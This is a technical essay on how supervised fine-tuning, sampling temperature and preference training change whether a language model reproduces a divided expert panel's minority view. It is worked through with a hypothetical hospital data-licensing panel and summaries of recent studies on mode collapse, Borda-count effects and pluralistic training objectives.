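The two lawyers who would refuse need a separate record from the ethicists because their doubt is about anonymity. A single entry reading "six refuse" would not show that better technical protection might satisfy only the lawyers, and new consent only the ethicists.

Such records take more of the experts' time than a vote. Oesterling and colleagues inferred their raters' rules from labels partly to save that time, and partly because people often can't say accurately how they reached a decision. Inaccurate self-reports matter less for an advisor, because the hospital's board needs a reason it can examine, whether or not that reason first persuaded the expert.

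It is also useful to keep each expert's own answer, even if the builder plans to train on something simpler. The builder can later use 20 attributed answers to work out the majority, the split by field or a written summary, but can't recover those answers from a majority label.

### What supervised fine-tuning learns

SFT adjusts a model to reduce its cross-entropy. For each training example, this is −ln q, where q is the probability that the model gives to the example's answer, and training lowers the average over all examples. Suppose the builder trains on the 20 experts' answers to the hospital's question, each reduced to one word. If the model gives "refuse" a probability of r, the average is

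L(r) = −0.7 ln(1 − r) − 0.3 ln r

The slope is zero where 0.7/(1 − r) = 0.3/r, which gives r = 0.3. The loss there is about 0.61. A model that gave "refuse" a probability of only 10% would have a loss of 0.76, and as r approaches zero the loss grows without limit, because the six refusals become ever less probable. Training on individual answers therefore moves the model towards the panel's 70/30 split and heavily penalizes erasing the minority.

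If the builder trains on the majority label instead, every example is labeled "license" and the loss becomes −ln(1 − r), which is lowest at r = 0, so the model learns a 100/0 split. The training method is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the vote that produced the labels.

A model that has learned the 70/30 split may still not show it in its answers. When a model answers, software can adjust its probabilities with a setting called temperature, T. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5, the ratio of 0.7 to 0.3 becomes 0.49 to 0.09, so the model says "license" about 84% of the time. At zero, the software always picks the most likely option, and every hospital gets the answer "license", just as if the builder had trained on the majority label. Builders who want consistent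 replies have a good reason to choose a low temperature, so they can easily suppress the minority position by accident.

Real answers are often paragraphs long, which complicates the arithmetic. Temperature applies to each token as the model writes it, not to the whole answer, so the experts' wording affects the result. Suppose the 14 experts in favor begin with "Yes", "License" or "Proceed", equally often, and the six against all begin with "No". Each favorable opening then has a probability of about 23%, and "No" has 30%. If the software always picked the most likely token, the advisor would refuse, even though most of the experts would license. At a temperature of 0.5, the advisor would refuse about 36% of the time, rather than 16%.

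Many long answers begin with neutral phrases that delay the choice between verdicts, and a model can combine one expert's premise with another's conclusion. A builder who wants the model to preserve the proportions of the experts' verdicts can reduce these problems by starting every training answer with the verdict in fixed wording and giving the reasons afterwards.

### Naming the expert's field

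The 30% figure for refusal is an average over four fields that disagree sharply. If the builder adds the expert's field to each training prompt, for example "Answer as a medical ethicist", the model can learn a separate split for each one. The same calculation applies to each prompt on its own, with these results:

| Field named in the prompt | "Refuse" at temperature 1 | "Refuse" at temperature 0.5 | Likeliest answer |
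|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 16% | License |
| Ethics | 80% | 94% | Refuse |
| Law | 40% | 31% | License |
| Science | 0% | 0% | License |
| Finance | 0% | 0% | License |

The tags reduce the lowest possible average loss from 0.61 to 0.29, so an expert's field accounts for about half of the uncertainty in the panel's answers. When the prompt names the ethicists' field, the model also still produces their objection at any temperature.

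Tags do less to preserve minority views within a field. Asked for the legal view at temperature zero, the advisor would always answer "license", and the two dissenting lawyers' views would never appear. A finer tag might help, such as one that records each lawyer's assumption about where the records will go. But finer tags leave fewer answers per tag, and five per field is already very few. Adding one more ethicist would change the 80% to either 67% or 83%. Tags also help only users who ask for a particular field, so they don't fix the default answer.

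### How well real models match the people they learn from

The calculations so far describe a perfect fit, which no real training run achieves. Several earlier studies found that language models gave less varied answers than the people they were supposed to represent, a problem called mode collapse. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) tested whether SFT itself causes mode collapse.

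They measure variety by the collision probability, C, the chance that two answers drawn independently for the same prompt are identical. C is the sum of the squared probabilities of the answers, so for the hospital panel's split it is 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58. The collision ratio, R, is the model's C divided by the people's. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as the people's, a higher ratio means mode collapse, and a lower one means too much variety. An advisor that always said "license" would have a ratio of 1/0.58, or 1.72, and one that split its answers evenly would have a ratio of 0.5/0.58, or 0.86.

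This ratio measures variety, not accuracy. An advisor that refused 70% of the time and licensed 30% would also score exactly 1, even though that reverses the panel's split. A builder who uses the ratio should also check the share of each answer.

Skobelev and colleagues prove that the two collision probabilities must come together as training improves:

|C(model) − C(people)| ≤ √KL

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the model's cross-entropy minus the lowest possible cross-entropy. For the advisor that gave "refuse" only 10%, KL is 0.76 − 0.61 = 0.15. The bound then allows a gap of at most 0.39, and the actual gap is 0.24.

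The proof relies on the collision probability being an average over pairs of answers, in which a matching pair counts as 1 and any other pair as 0. Two distributions can't differ in such an average by more than their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to √(KL/2). A pair of independent answers has twice the KL of a single answer, so the limit for pairs is √KL. If training brings the KL close to zero, the model's variety has to come close to the people's.

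With limited data, a model's answers can end up more or less varied than those of the people it learned from. Skobelev and colleagues divide the expected gap into three parts: how much the model's probabilities vary between training runs, the square of their average error, and how that error lines up with the answers people favor. The first two always make the model less varied, while the third can make it more or less varied and sometimes outweighs the others.

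An extreme case shows why variation between runs matters. Suppose many hospitals each train an advisor on one expert drawn at random from the panel. About 70% of the advisors would always say "license" and 30% would always say "refuse". Together they would match the panel, but each one would have a collision ratio of 1.72. In experiments with thousands of small models trained on artificial languages, the researchers found both too little variety and too much, depending on the starting model and the amount of data.

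Their main test used real survey data from the General Social Survey and the American National Election Studies, which are both US surveys, and from the World Values Survey, which covers many countries. They fine-tuned four small models on this data, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3.5, with 2 to 4 billion parameters each. Each prompt described a demographic group, asked a survey question and listed the options, and the model chose one. The researchers compared each model's probabilities with people's actual answers for thousands of combinations of question and group, each with at least 60 respondents.

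Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had median collision ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, so their answers had roughly one-third to two-thirds the variety of human answers. With more than about 3,000 training examples, the median was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. The improvement also held when the researchers compared the models with respondents whose answers were not used in training.

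Fine-tuning on a small dataset could reduce variety, however. The remaining model, Qwen3.5-2B, started close to the human level of variety. Early in fine-tuning, its median ratio on the General Social Survey rose to 2.22, which meant it had lost more than half of its initial variety, and it recovered only with more data. The other three models stayed close to their starting ratios when the dataset was very small.

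These results are encouraging for a builder with enough data. Each training example was one person's answer to one question, so 20 experts would produce 3,000 examples by answering 150 questions each. But 3,000 examples might not be enough for an advisor, because the surveys asked people to choose from a list, whereas experts write explanations. Even when the median is close to 1, the model can also be badly wrong on particular questions, perhaps including the one a hospital cares about.

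Skobelev and colleagues also tested longer outputs, using computer programs people had written to solve set problems. Whole programs are almost never identical, so the researchers measured how similar their structures were. The median ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64, with the Qwen models too varied and the Gemma models not varied enough. Fine-tuning moved all four ratios closer to 1, so the effect isn't limited to single-word answers, although similar structure in code is very different from similar reasoning in ethics.

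### When every question has one model answer

Other recent studies report that SFT does narrow a model's answers. Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on mathematics problems with one worked solution for each. Its single-attempt accuracy rose from 48.1% to 62.4%, and its final answers varied less over repeated attempts, with their entropy falling from 2.45 to 0.85.

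Some of that fall is welcome, because a model that makes fewer mistakes gives fewer different answers. But better accuracy can't explain all of it, because a model trained by reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher accuracy, 63.5%, with an entropy of 1.35.

Khan and colleagues propose a way to restore some variety. They save ten versions of the model during an ordinary training run, collect an answer to each problem from every version, and train a fresh copy on a mixture of those answers and the original solutions. The new model had an accuracy of 62.8% and an entropy of 1.28. Given 100 attempts at a problem, it found the right answer 74.0% of the time, compared with 66.0% after ordinary SFT. For an expert panel, though, the extra answers would come from the model, not the experts, so they could not restore a dissent missing from the original data.

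*LP-SFT* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) examines the same problem one token at a time. The researchers counted how many alternative tokens with at least 5% probability in the base model fell below 0.1% after fine-tuning. With ordinary SFT, between 3.7% and 13.3% of them did, depending on the model. The paper's own method reduced that range to between 0.8% and 1.8%.

The method adds a second term to the training loss. This term penalizes changes in the relative probabilities of the base model's ten most likely tokens, excluding the token in the training answer. Suppose the base model gives "license" 50%, "refuse" 30% and "delay" 20%, and the training answer is "license". Training can raise "license" to 90%, but the penalty is lowest if "refuse" and "delay" keep their three-to-two ratio, at 6% and 4%.

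In most tests, this helped models keep more than one way to solve a problem. Fine-tuned this way on general instructions, Qwen3-14B solved 87.6% of a set of mathematics problems within 16 attempts, compared with 81.0% after ordinary SFT. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, which did better at mathematics with ordinary SFT. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger base models have more reliable alternatives to preserve.

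This method does not protect the minority position among the experts. It allows the probability of "license" to rise to 99.9%, as long as the other two options keep their ratio to each other. The alternatives it does protect are those to which the base model already gave a high probability, and these may not include the ethicists' argument.

These findings are compatible with those of Skobelev and colleagues, because cross-entropy moves a model towards whatever answers are in its training data. When many people answer the same survey question, the data contain their disagreement and the model can learn it, but when each problem comes with one solution, a perfect fit puts all the probability on that solution. Khan and colleagues argue that training on a single reference gives no support to other valid answers, but that this does not mean that SFT must always cause collapse.

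The length of training also differed. Khan and colleagues' model reached its 62.4% accuracy after 5,000 training steps. Of the points they checked, its loss on unseen problems was lowest at step 1,000 and had more than doubled by the end, a sign that the model was memorizing its examples. Skobelev and colleagues' survey results came from models whose training had stopped early.

A panel's written answers fall between these two situations. Twenty experts can begin their answers to the same question in 20 different ways. But after a sentence or two, each expert's text is unique, so the model has only one continuation of it to learn from. Training could therefore reproduce the split between "license" and "refuse" quite well while narrowing the arguments that follow. The practical advice is to collect several experts' answers to every question, set some aside, and stop training when the loss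 on those stops improving.

### One answer at a time

Even if training reproduces the panel's 70/30 split perfectly, a board that asks once gets a single verdict drawn at random, with no indication of who held it, why, or on what conditions. The attributed records contain this information, but the advisor can't learn it from training answers that contain only a verdict.

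## How preference training magnifies a majority

Supervised fine-tuning on individual answers pulls a model towards the panel's 70/30 split. Preference training teaches the model to produce high-scoring answers, and the split affects the result only through those scores. The model can become almost certain to give the answer favoured by a modest majority, even when the data include every expert's vote.

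### From votes to probabilities

In RLHF, training adjusts the model's probabilities, π, to maximize

average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ base)

The KL divergence penalizes the model for moving away from the base model, and a larger β weakens the penalty. Halpern and colleagues give the solution for an idealized model that can take on any set of probabilities:

π(answer) = base(answer) × exp(β × reward) / Z

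Dividing by Z, the sum of base × exp(β × reward) over all possible answers, makes the probabilities add up to one. The objective equals a constant minus (1/β) times the divergence between π and this solution. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so no other π does as well. DPO is designed to reach the same solution.

The rewards come from comparisons between answers. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the share of people who prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + exp(−gap)), where the gap is A's reward minus B's. Fourteen of the 20 hospital experts prefer "license" to "refuse", so the best-fitting gap is ln(0.7/0.3) = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85. Training then multiplies the base model's odds of "license" against "refuse" by exp(0.85β), or (7/3)^β. The table shows how often the trained model would refuse.

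| Base model refuses | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 79% | 62% | 11.5% |
| 50% | 30% | 15.5% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 2.0% | 0.16% |
| 1% | 0.43% | 0.19% | 0.015% |

If the base model starts at 50/50, β = 1 reproduces the panel's 70/30 split, and β = 5 gives about 98.6/1.4. Raising β here has a similar effect to lowering the sampling temperature, so β = 2 gives nearly the same refusal rate as sampling the 70/30 model at a temperature of 0.5. A builder can quickly reset the temperature, but preference training changes the model itself.

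Magnifying a narrow majority takes a larger β. A 51/49 vote gives a reward gap of only 0.04, so β = 5 produces a 55/45 split, and reaching 98/2 takes a β of about 100. With no penalty, the model would always give the answer that 51% prefer. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β.

### When the base model already leans

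In the rest of the table, the result depends on where the base model started. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that even a perfect reward model, used at β = 1, reproduces people's preferences only if the base model gives the answers equal probability. Otherwise, the trained model's odds between two answers are people's odds multiplied by the base model's. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, a minority preference practically vanishes because the base model gave it almost no probability. Stopping training early reduces the bias but can't remove it, because the training objective's optimum is itself biased. Replacing the KL penalty with related measures of distance doesn't remove it either.

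Language models often assign one whole text far more probability than another. Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of responses to the same prompts with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two small and now old models. In many pairs, one response had nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is part of the reason, because every extra token lowers a text's probability. If each token has a probability of one half, an answer ten tokens longer than its rival is about 1,000 times less likely.

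This is weaker evidence about positions than about texts. An ethicist could word a refusal in thousands of ways, and the probability of refusing is the sum of the probabilities of all those wordings. One long refusal may be 1,000 times less likely than one short approval even if the model refuses as often as it approves. A builder using the table should ask the base model the question many times and count the verdicts, rather than compare the probabilities of two particular answers.

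The base model can also lean toward the answer that a minority of experts support. If it refused 90% of the time before training, it would still refuse 79% of the time after training at β = 1, although 70% of the panel would license. An answer that the base model rarely gives is therefore at risk whether or not most experts support it.

### Why the penalty doesn't preserve variety

The penalty holds the model near its starting point. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that this prevents mode collapse, because the best solution gives some probability to every answer that the base model could give. The proof is sound, but its guarantee is very weak for a minority position, since a refusal rate of 0.015% satisfies it as well as one of 30%.

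GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the same kind of objective. They argue that correct optimisation reduces diversity because the best solution is itself highly concentrated, so a better training algorithm would only reach that solution more reliably. They name two common conditions for this, a weak penalty and equal rewards for different correct answers.

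When two answers earn the same reward, the exponential factor is the same for both, so training doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities, however large β is. If the hospital's builder gave a well-argued refusal the same reward as a well-argued approval, a base model that refused 1% of the time would still refuse 1% of the time after training.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards a single answer to the reward term of the objective. A model gets the highest average reward by always giving the top-scoring answer, and the penalty only counteracts that pressure. A builder who relies on the penalty has to tune it carefully.

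All these calculations assume that the model can reach the ideal solution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model that can't, when rewards only mark answers as valid or invalid. The ideal solution is to produce all the valid answers in the base model's proportions. A real model may be unable to do this without also producing some invalid answers, but it can easily repeat one valid answer every time. When the penalty is weak, repeating that answer scores better overall. This prediction is qualitative, so a builder can't use it to calculate how much variety a given model would lose.

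### How one score can defeat the majority

With three or more possible answers, the majority's favorite can lose. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, showed that a single reward model fitted to people with different preferences ranks answers by Borda count. Under this voting rule, an answer earns one point each time a voter ranks it above another answer.

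Suppose the hospital's experts could also recommend a pilot with a few hundred records and a review after a year. Eleven experts rank the options license, pilot, refuse. The other nine rank them pilot, refuse, license.

| Answer | Points from the 11 | Points from the 9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 11 | 18 | 29 |
| License | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| Refuse | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Preference training favors pilot, although a majority of the experts put license first and license would beat either rival by 11 to 9 in a direct vote. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the comparisons gives pilot a reward about 0.53 above license, and license about 0.99 above refuse. Starting from a base model that gives the three options equal probability, training at β = 1 produces 55% pilot, 33% license and 12% refuse. Training at β = 5 produces 93% pilot, almost no refuse, and only 7% license, the majority's first choice.

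When the reward model fits the comparisons as well as possible, its predicted win rate for each answer against a randomly drawn rival equals the answer's actual win rate. The predicted rate rises with the reward, so an answer with a higher win rate must have a higher reward. An answer's win rate is its Borda score on a different scale, so the rewards rank answers by Borda score. Halpern and colleagues' version of this proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can give each answer any reward, conditions that real reward models only approximate.

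Whether "pilot" is a bad outcome is debatable. No expert ranks it last, and the Borda count tends to favor answers that most people can accept over answers with strong supporters and strong opponents. A hospital might be happy with that, but the Borda count also favors bland answers, and a board that heard only "run a pilot" would not learn that 11 of the 20 experts would go further. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that preference training applies such a voting rule even when its designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine people's views.

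The result also depends on which answers the experts compare. In the example, license wins 55% of its comparisons against either rival. Pilot wins 45% of its comparisons with license and all of its comparisons with refuse, so its score rises as refuse appears more often. License scores higher when refuse makes up less than 10% of the candidate answers, and pilot scores higher when it makes up more. Developers often have a model write the candidate answers, so the mix it produces can decide the winner before any expert votes. Including several near-identical versions of one answer can also decide the winner.

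A comparison also records only which answer an expert prefers, not how strongly. Suppose six experts think licensing would be a disaster, worth minus ten points on a common scale, while the other 14 think it would bring a modest benefit of two points. The total is 28 points for licensing and 60 against, yet the comparisons still show a 70/30 majority in favor. In an example from *Distributional Preference Learning*, the learned reward gives too little weight to a minority of low-income students who care a great deal about information on Pell Grants, US government grants for students in financial need. Asking experts how strongly they feel would help only if they used the scale in the same way and didn't exaggerate.

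Many developers avoid conflicting comparisons by taking a majority vote on each pair before training. Halpern and colleagues note that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many pairwise votes they win. License would then come first, with two wins to pilot's one. However, the training data now records the 11-to-9 votes as unanimous, and the reward model can always fit a unanimous vote better by widening the reward gap. The gap therefore keeps growing for as long as the model trains, and license gains far more than the experts' narrow preference would justify.

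### What happens after training on one side

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested what happens to a model once training has led it to favor one side. It used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers. The questions cover six value dimensions, such as individual goals versus duties to a group, and detailed planning versus flexibility. For example, one question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open.

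For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each side, making 12 runs per model. They trained Llama-3.1, Gemma-4 and GPT-4.1 mini with SFT, and also used RLHF on Llama-3.1 and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini. They trained on 1,417 of the questions and tested on the other 1,536. The test set included every question about work and family, so the researchers could see whether the effects spread to new topics.

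The researchers measured three things. The default is how often the model picks the trained side when the prompt names no perspective. Steerability is the share of questions on which the model answers from each side when instructed to. Recognition is the share on which the model can match each answer to its side. The table gives the averages for Llama-3.1, and its last column shows the effect of a repair they tried afterwards.

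| Measure | Before training | After SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows either side on request | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognizes both sides' answers | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The change in the default, which Dierking and colleagues call default collapse, is unsurprising because the models were trained toward it. The loss of steerability is more worrying, because an advisor trained only on "license" might be unable to give the ethicists' answer even when a board member asked for it. On work and family questions, which the models had never seen in training, the default also reached 99% and steerability fell to 1%.

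However, the main runs trained toward one side only, with the majority view already set as the target. They don't show whether training on a divided panel's individual answers would have the same effect. In the hospital's case, they most closely match a builder who trains on the majority label.

The two kinds of loss also don't always occur together. With DPO, the default collapsed almost completely at every strength tested, but steerability and recognition stayed above 80% at β = 0.5 and fell below 25% at β = 20. A builder who wants a firm default and can accept weaker optimisation may therefore be able to keep the other side available on request.

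#### When some of the labels disagree

The RLHF runs resemble a divided panel more closely. Dierking and colleagues fitted some reward models to preferences that all favored the trained side, and others to data in which they flipped the preference on 25% or 45% of the questions. The table shows how often the resulting models picked the trained side by default.

| Preferences for the trained side | β = 5 | β = 1,000 |
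|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52% | 92% |
| 75% | 58% | 93% |
| 55% | 47% | 70% |

Under strong optimisation, a 75% majority had the same effect as unanimity. This happened because reward models fitted to the 75/25 data scored the majority side higher on at least 83% of the test questions in every dimension, and usually on more than 90%. The 55/45 reward models performed close to chance and produced tiny reward gaps, but strong optimisation still turned those gaps into a visible lean.

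Each training question in these runs carried a single preference, so the runs don't reproduce a 14-to-6 vote on one question. The reward model was trained on three questions answered one way for every one answered the other way, and it generalized from the more common pattern. If it had been trained on many experts' votes on each question, it could have learned how divided they were. This is a risk for an advisor when each expert answers different questions, because a reward model trained on such data can treat the dissenters' answers as noise.

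A β of 1,000 is less extreme than it sounds because the rewards were small. The reward models trained for only six or seven steps, and even with unanimous data, the median reward gaps between the two sides ranged from 0.08 to 0.50. At the weakest settings, the base model's lean determined the outcome, as the exponential formula suggests. When β was 10, the models on several dimensions ended on the side the base model already favored, whichever side the researchers had rewarded.

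Some of the RLHF figures are unreliable. The researchers scored multiple-choice answers by comparing the probabilities of the letters A and B, but at β = 10 the models put an average of only 13% of their probability on those two letters. They also ran each configuration only once, so the variation between runs is unknown. The SFT result is more reliable. In the six runs where the final model still put at least 80% of its probability on the two letters, steerability was at most 0.9%.

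#### Can't or won't

A model that fails to give the other side's answer may not know that answer, or may know it and still not give it. In the CDEval tests, most steering failures occurred on questions where recognition had also failed, which suggests the first explanation. Dierking and colleagues then trained the Llama-3.1 models that SFT had collapsed only to identify which answer fitted which side. Steerability rose from near zero to 95%, although this training included no instructions to adopt a perspective. The models' defaults mostly did not change.

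This repair requires few resources, and it suggests that a builder can restore access to dissent while keeping a consistent default. It doesn't prove that lost recognition causes lost steerability, because the two kinds of prompt had similar wording and practice on one may have helped directly with the other. The repair also had side effects. One of the 12 models went back to picking the trained side on only 35% of questions, and another gave valid free-text answers only 21% of the time.

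A smaller test on US political survey questions further complicates the explanation. After SFT towards either very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans, steerability fell from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Recognition training still raised steerability to 66%, so the method seems more reliable than the explanation for why it works.

Free-text answers showed a milder loss. A language model rated how strongly each answer favored the requested side, on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement. When the prompt asked for the side opposed to training, the average rating fell from 6.28 before SFT to 5.12 afterwards. The same models almost never picked that side's answer in multiple-choice tests, but they could still argue for it in free text. For an advisor that writes explanations, the multiple-choice figures probably overstate the damage.

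With RLHF, the free-text loss depended more on how long training lasted than on β, and the most weakly optimized models ended up least steerable. A builder can't assume that a small β will preserve the ethicists' case in written advice. (Dierking and colleagues also propose stance-distribution matching, which changes the training objective to control how often each perspective appears.)

### Do aligned models merge the views instead?

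*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake et al., 2024) offers a more optimistic reading of earlier findings that aligned models give less diverse answers to open-ended questions. It attributes most of the apparent loss of diversity to alignment removing irrelevant and unhelpful answers and producing longer responses that combine information from several of the base model's separate answers. Prompting a model to behave like an assistant had a similar effect to fine-tuning. If this explanation is right, repeated answers look alike partly because each one already contains several views.

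The hospital would welcome such a change. A base model might answer "license" in seven of ten replies and "refuse" in the other three, while the aligned model gives the case for each in every reply. A test that counted different answers would show a loss of diversity, even though every board would now hear the ethicists' objection.

Dierking and colleagues' free-text results show that training doesn't always merge the two sides. After SFT, the average score of the collapsed models' default answers moved from a neutral 4.00 to 6.09, towards the trained side, whereas merging would have kept it near 4. With RLHF, the average rose with training strength, from 4.42 at β = 5 to 6.16 at β = 1,000, although at the higher strength the judge rejected about a third of the answers as malformed.

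That doesn't refute Lake and colleagues' finding. They studied ordinary alignment, where people may reward an answer for covering more ground, whereas Dierking and colleagues never offered their models a merged answer to learn from. An average stance score can also fail to detect an answer that recommends one side but fairly reports the other. Both findings are plausible if a model merges views when training rewards merging and drops them when it doesn't.

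The Borda count shows how much support a merged answer would need from the hospital panel. Suppose the experts rank "license", "refuse" and a merged answer that reports both positions. The 14 put license first and refuse last, the six do the reverse, and everyone puts the merged answer second. License then gets 28 points, the merged answer 20 and refuse 12, so the merged answer loses even though no expert ranks it last. If five of the 14 decide that the board should hear both sides and move the merged answer to first place, it wins by 25 points to 23. A builder can influence the result by including merged answers among the candidates and asking the experts which reply would best inform the board, instead of which verdict they agree with.

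## Training objectives that protect minority positions

A builder can change the training objective, as well as which answers the experts compare, so that training no longer aims only for the highest average score. This change disadvantages some experts more than others, and the hospital panel is small enough to calculate how much.

Suppose the advisor answers only "license" or "refuse", and answers "refuse" with probability p. Its expected agreement with a field is the chance that its answer matches that of a random expert in that field. Four of the five ethicists would refuse, so agreement with ethics is 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), or 0.2 + 0.6p. For law it is 0.6 − 0.2p, and for science and finance it is 1 − p each. The average over the four fields is 0.7 − 0.4p.

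| Rule | p | Ethics | Law | Science and finance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Proportional answers | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Protect the worst-off field | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Every refusal lowers the average, so a builder who wants the highest average never lets the advisor refuse. Answering in the panel's own proportions raises agreement with ethics by 0.18 but lowers the average by 0.12. To protect the worst-off field, the builder raises p until ethics is no longer behind the others, at p = 0.5.

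Protecting the worst-off group produces a coin toss whenever one group leans towards refusal and another towards licensing, whatever the size of the groups. A coin toss agrees equally with every group, but only because it matches anyone's answer half the time. The result would be the same if a single expert who opposed the other 19 counted as a group. How the experts are grouped therefore matters more under this rule than under the other two.

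The three rules rest on different ideas of fairness. Maximizing the average lets the finance specialists' gains make up for the ethicists' losses. Proportional answers assume that each expert is entitled to an equal share of influence. The third rule gives priority to whichever group the advisor serves worst, even if everyone else loses more than that group gains.

On questions of fact, protecting minority positions can make an advisor less accurate. Suppose the majority is right on 90% of questions that split the panel 70/30. An advisor that always follows the majority is right 90% of the time. One that gives each position in proportion to its support is right 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66%, of the time, and one that picks between the two positions with equal probability is right 50% of the time. Answering in proportion is more accurate than following the majority only if the majority is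 wrong more than half the time, and a builder who knew that would do better to reweight the experts. These protective rules make more sense for conflicts of value, where there may be no correct answer.

Five training methods put these rules, or alternatives to them, into practice.

| Method | Who sets the target | Data it needs | Kind of pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | The builder, by choosing which groups to protect | Comparisons linked to the people who made them | None of the three directly; it seeks one default that serves no group badly |
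| Population-proportional alignment | The panel, through its makeup | Every expert's comparisons, without names or fields | Distributional |
| Stance-distribution matching | The builder, who writes down the proportions | A reward model, and a judge that classifies answers by position | Distributional |
| Spectrum Tuning | The people whose answers are in the training data | Many answers from the same person or group | Distributional and steerable |
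| Overton reinforcement learning | Whoever lists the views an answer should cover | A list of views for each training question | Overton |

### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, introduced the third rule to preference training. They begin with a proof about ordinary RLHF. A single reward model fits the average of all groups' preferences, so an advisor trained on it serves each group less well than an advisor trained for that group alone. They show that the loss is at least a constant times

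ε × (1 − the group's share of the population)

where ε measures how far the group's preferences stand apart from everyone else's. Small groups with unusual views therefore have the largest guaranteed loss, and it also grows with the square of the optimisation strength.

This impossibility result is narrower than its name suggests. Most ethicists want the advisor to say "refuse" and every finance specialist wants "license", so no single advisor can fully satisfy both groups, however many reward models the builder trains. Separate reward models only let the builder see each group's loss and decide how to divide the loss between them.

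The method has two stages. The first uses an algorithm called expectation–maximisation to group people by their choices. The builder picks the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The algorithm assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts their comparisons, refits each reward model to the people assigned to it, and repeats until the groups stop changing. A builder who already has a reward model for each field can skip this stage. In the second stage, the training software repeatedly finds the group whose reward model gives the advisor's current answers the lowest average score, and adjusts the advisor to raise that score. The usual penalty for moving away from the base model still applies.

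Finding the worst-off group requires comparing scores from different reward models, so the builder first has to put their scores on a common scale. A Bradley–Terry model uses only the gaps between scores, so adding ten points to every score in the ethicists' reward model would leave its predictions unchanged, but the ethicists would no longer look worst off.

To test single reward models, Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with different preferences, and varied the groups' relative size.

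| Majority to minority | Accuracy on majority's choices | Accuracy on minority's choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

A two-to-one majority was enough to make the reward model slightly less accurate for the minority than guessing, which would score 50%. The hospital's 14-to-6 split is more lopsided.

They then trained Tulu2-7B, a small and now old model, and had GPT-4 compare its answers with the original model's. Judged by the minority's preferences, MaxMin-RLHF won between 55.6% and 60.0% of comparisons on three datasets, while ordinary RLHF on ten-to-one data won about 45%. The majority did no worse. However, the groups that supplied the MaxMin reward models seem to have been equal in size, so ordinary RLHF on evenly mixed data is the fairer comparison. Compared with that baseline, the minority gained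 only two to eight points, on 50 test prompts.

The majority also had little to lose, because the two groups' preferences were partly compatible. In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated people wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced long, positive reviews, and MaxMin-RLHF produced short, positive ones. A review can be both short and positive, but the hospital can't both license and refuse. MaxMin-RLHF is most promising where some answer is acceptable to every group and ordinary training wouldn't produce it.

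A large panel may have more distinct views than the builder can train reward models for. Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* that a few representative rankings can always give each answer its proportional share of high places, but can't always reproduce how the panel splits on every pair of answers.

### Matching the panel's proportions

The simplest way to answer in proportion is to pick an expert at random and give that expert's first choice, a rule called random dictatorship. But a builder with only comparison data may not know the experts' first choices. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that two panels can produce identical comparisons even though different shares of their members rank each answer first.

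Their method uses the comparisons to limit what those shares could be. Everyone who ranks "refuse" first must prefer it to every rival. So the share of experts who rank it first can't exceed its worst result against any one rival. Call this limit u. The method gives each answer a probability of

u / (the sum of u over all answers)

With only two answers, the limits are 0.7 for "license" and 0.3 for "refuse", and the method reproduces the panel's split exactly. It also works on the earlier example, in which 11 experts put license first and nine put pilot first, but ordinary preference training favored pilot. There the limits are 0.55 for license, 0.45 for pilot and zero for refuse, which match the share of experts who put each answer first.

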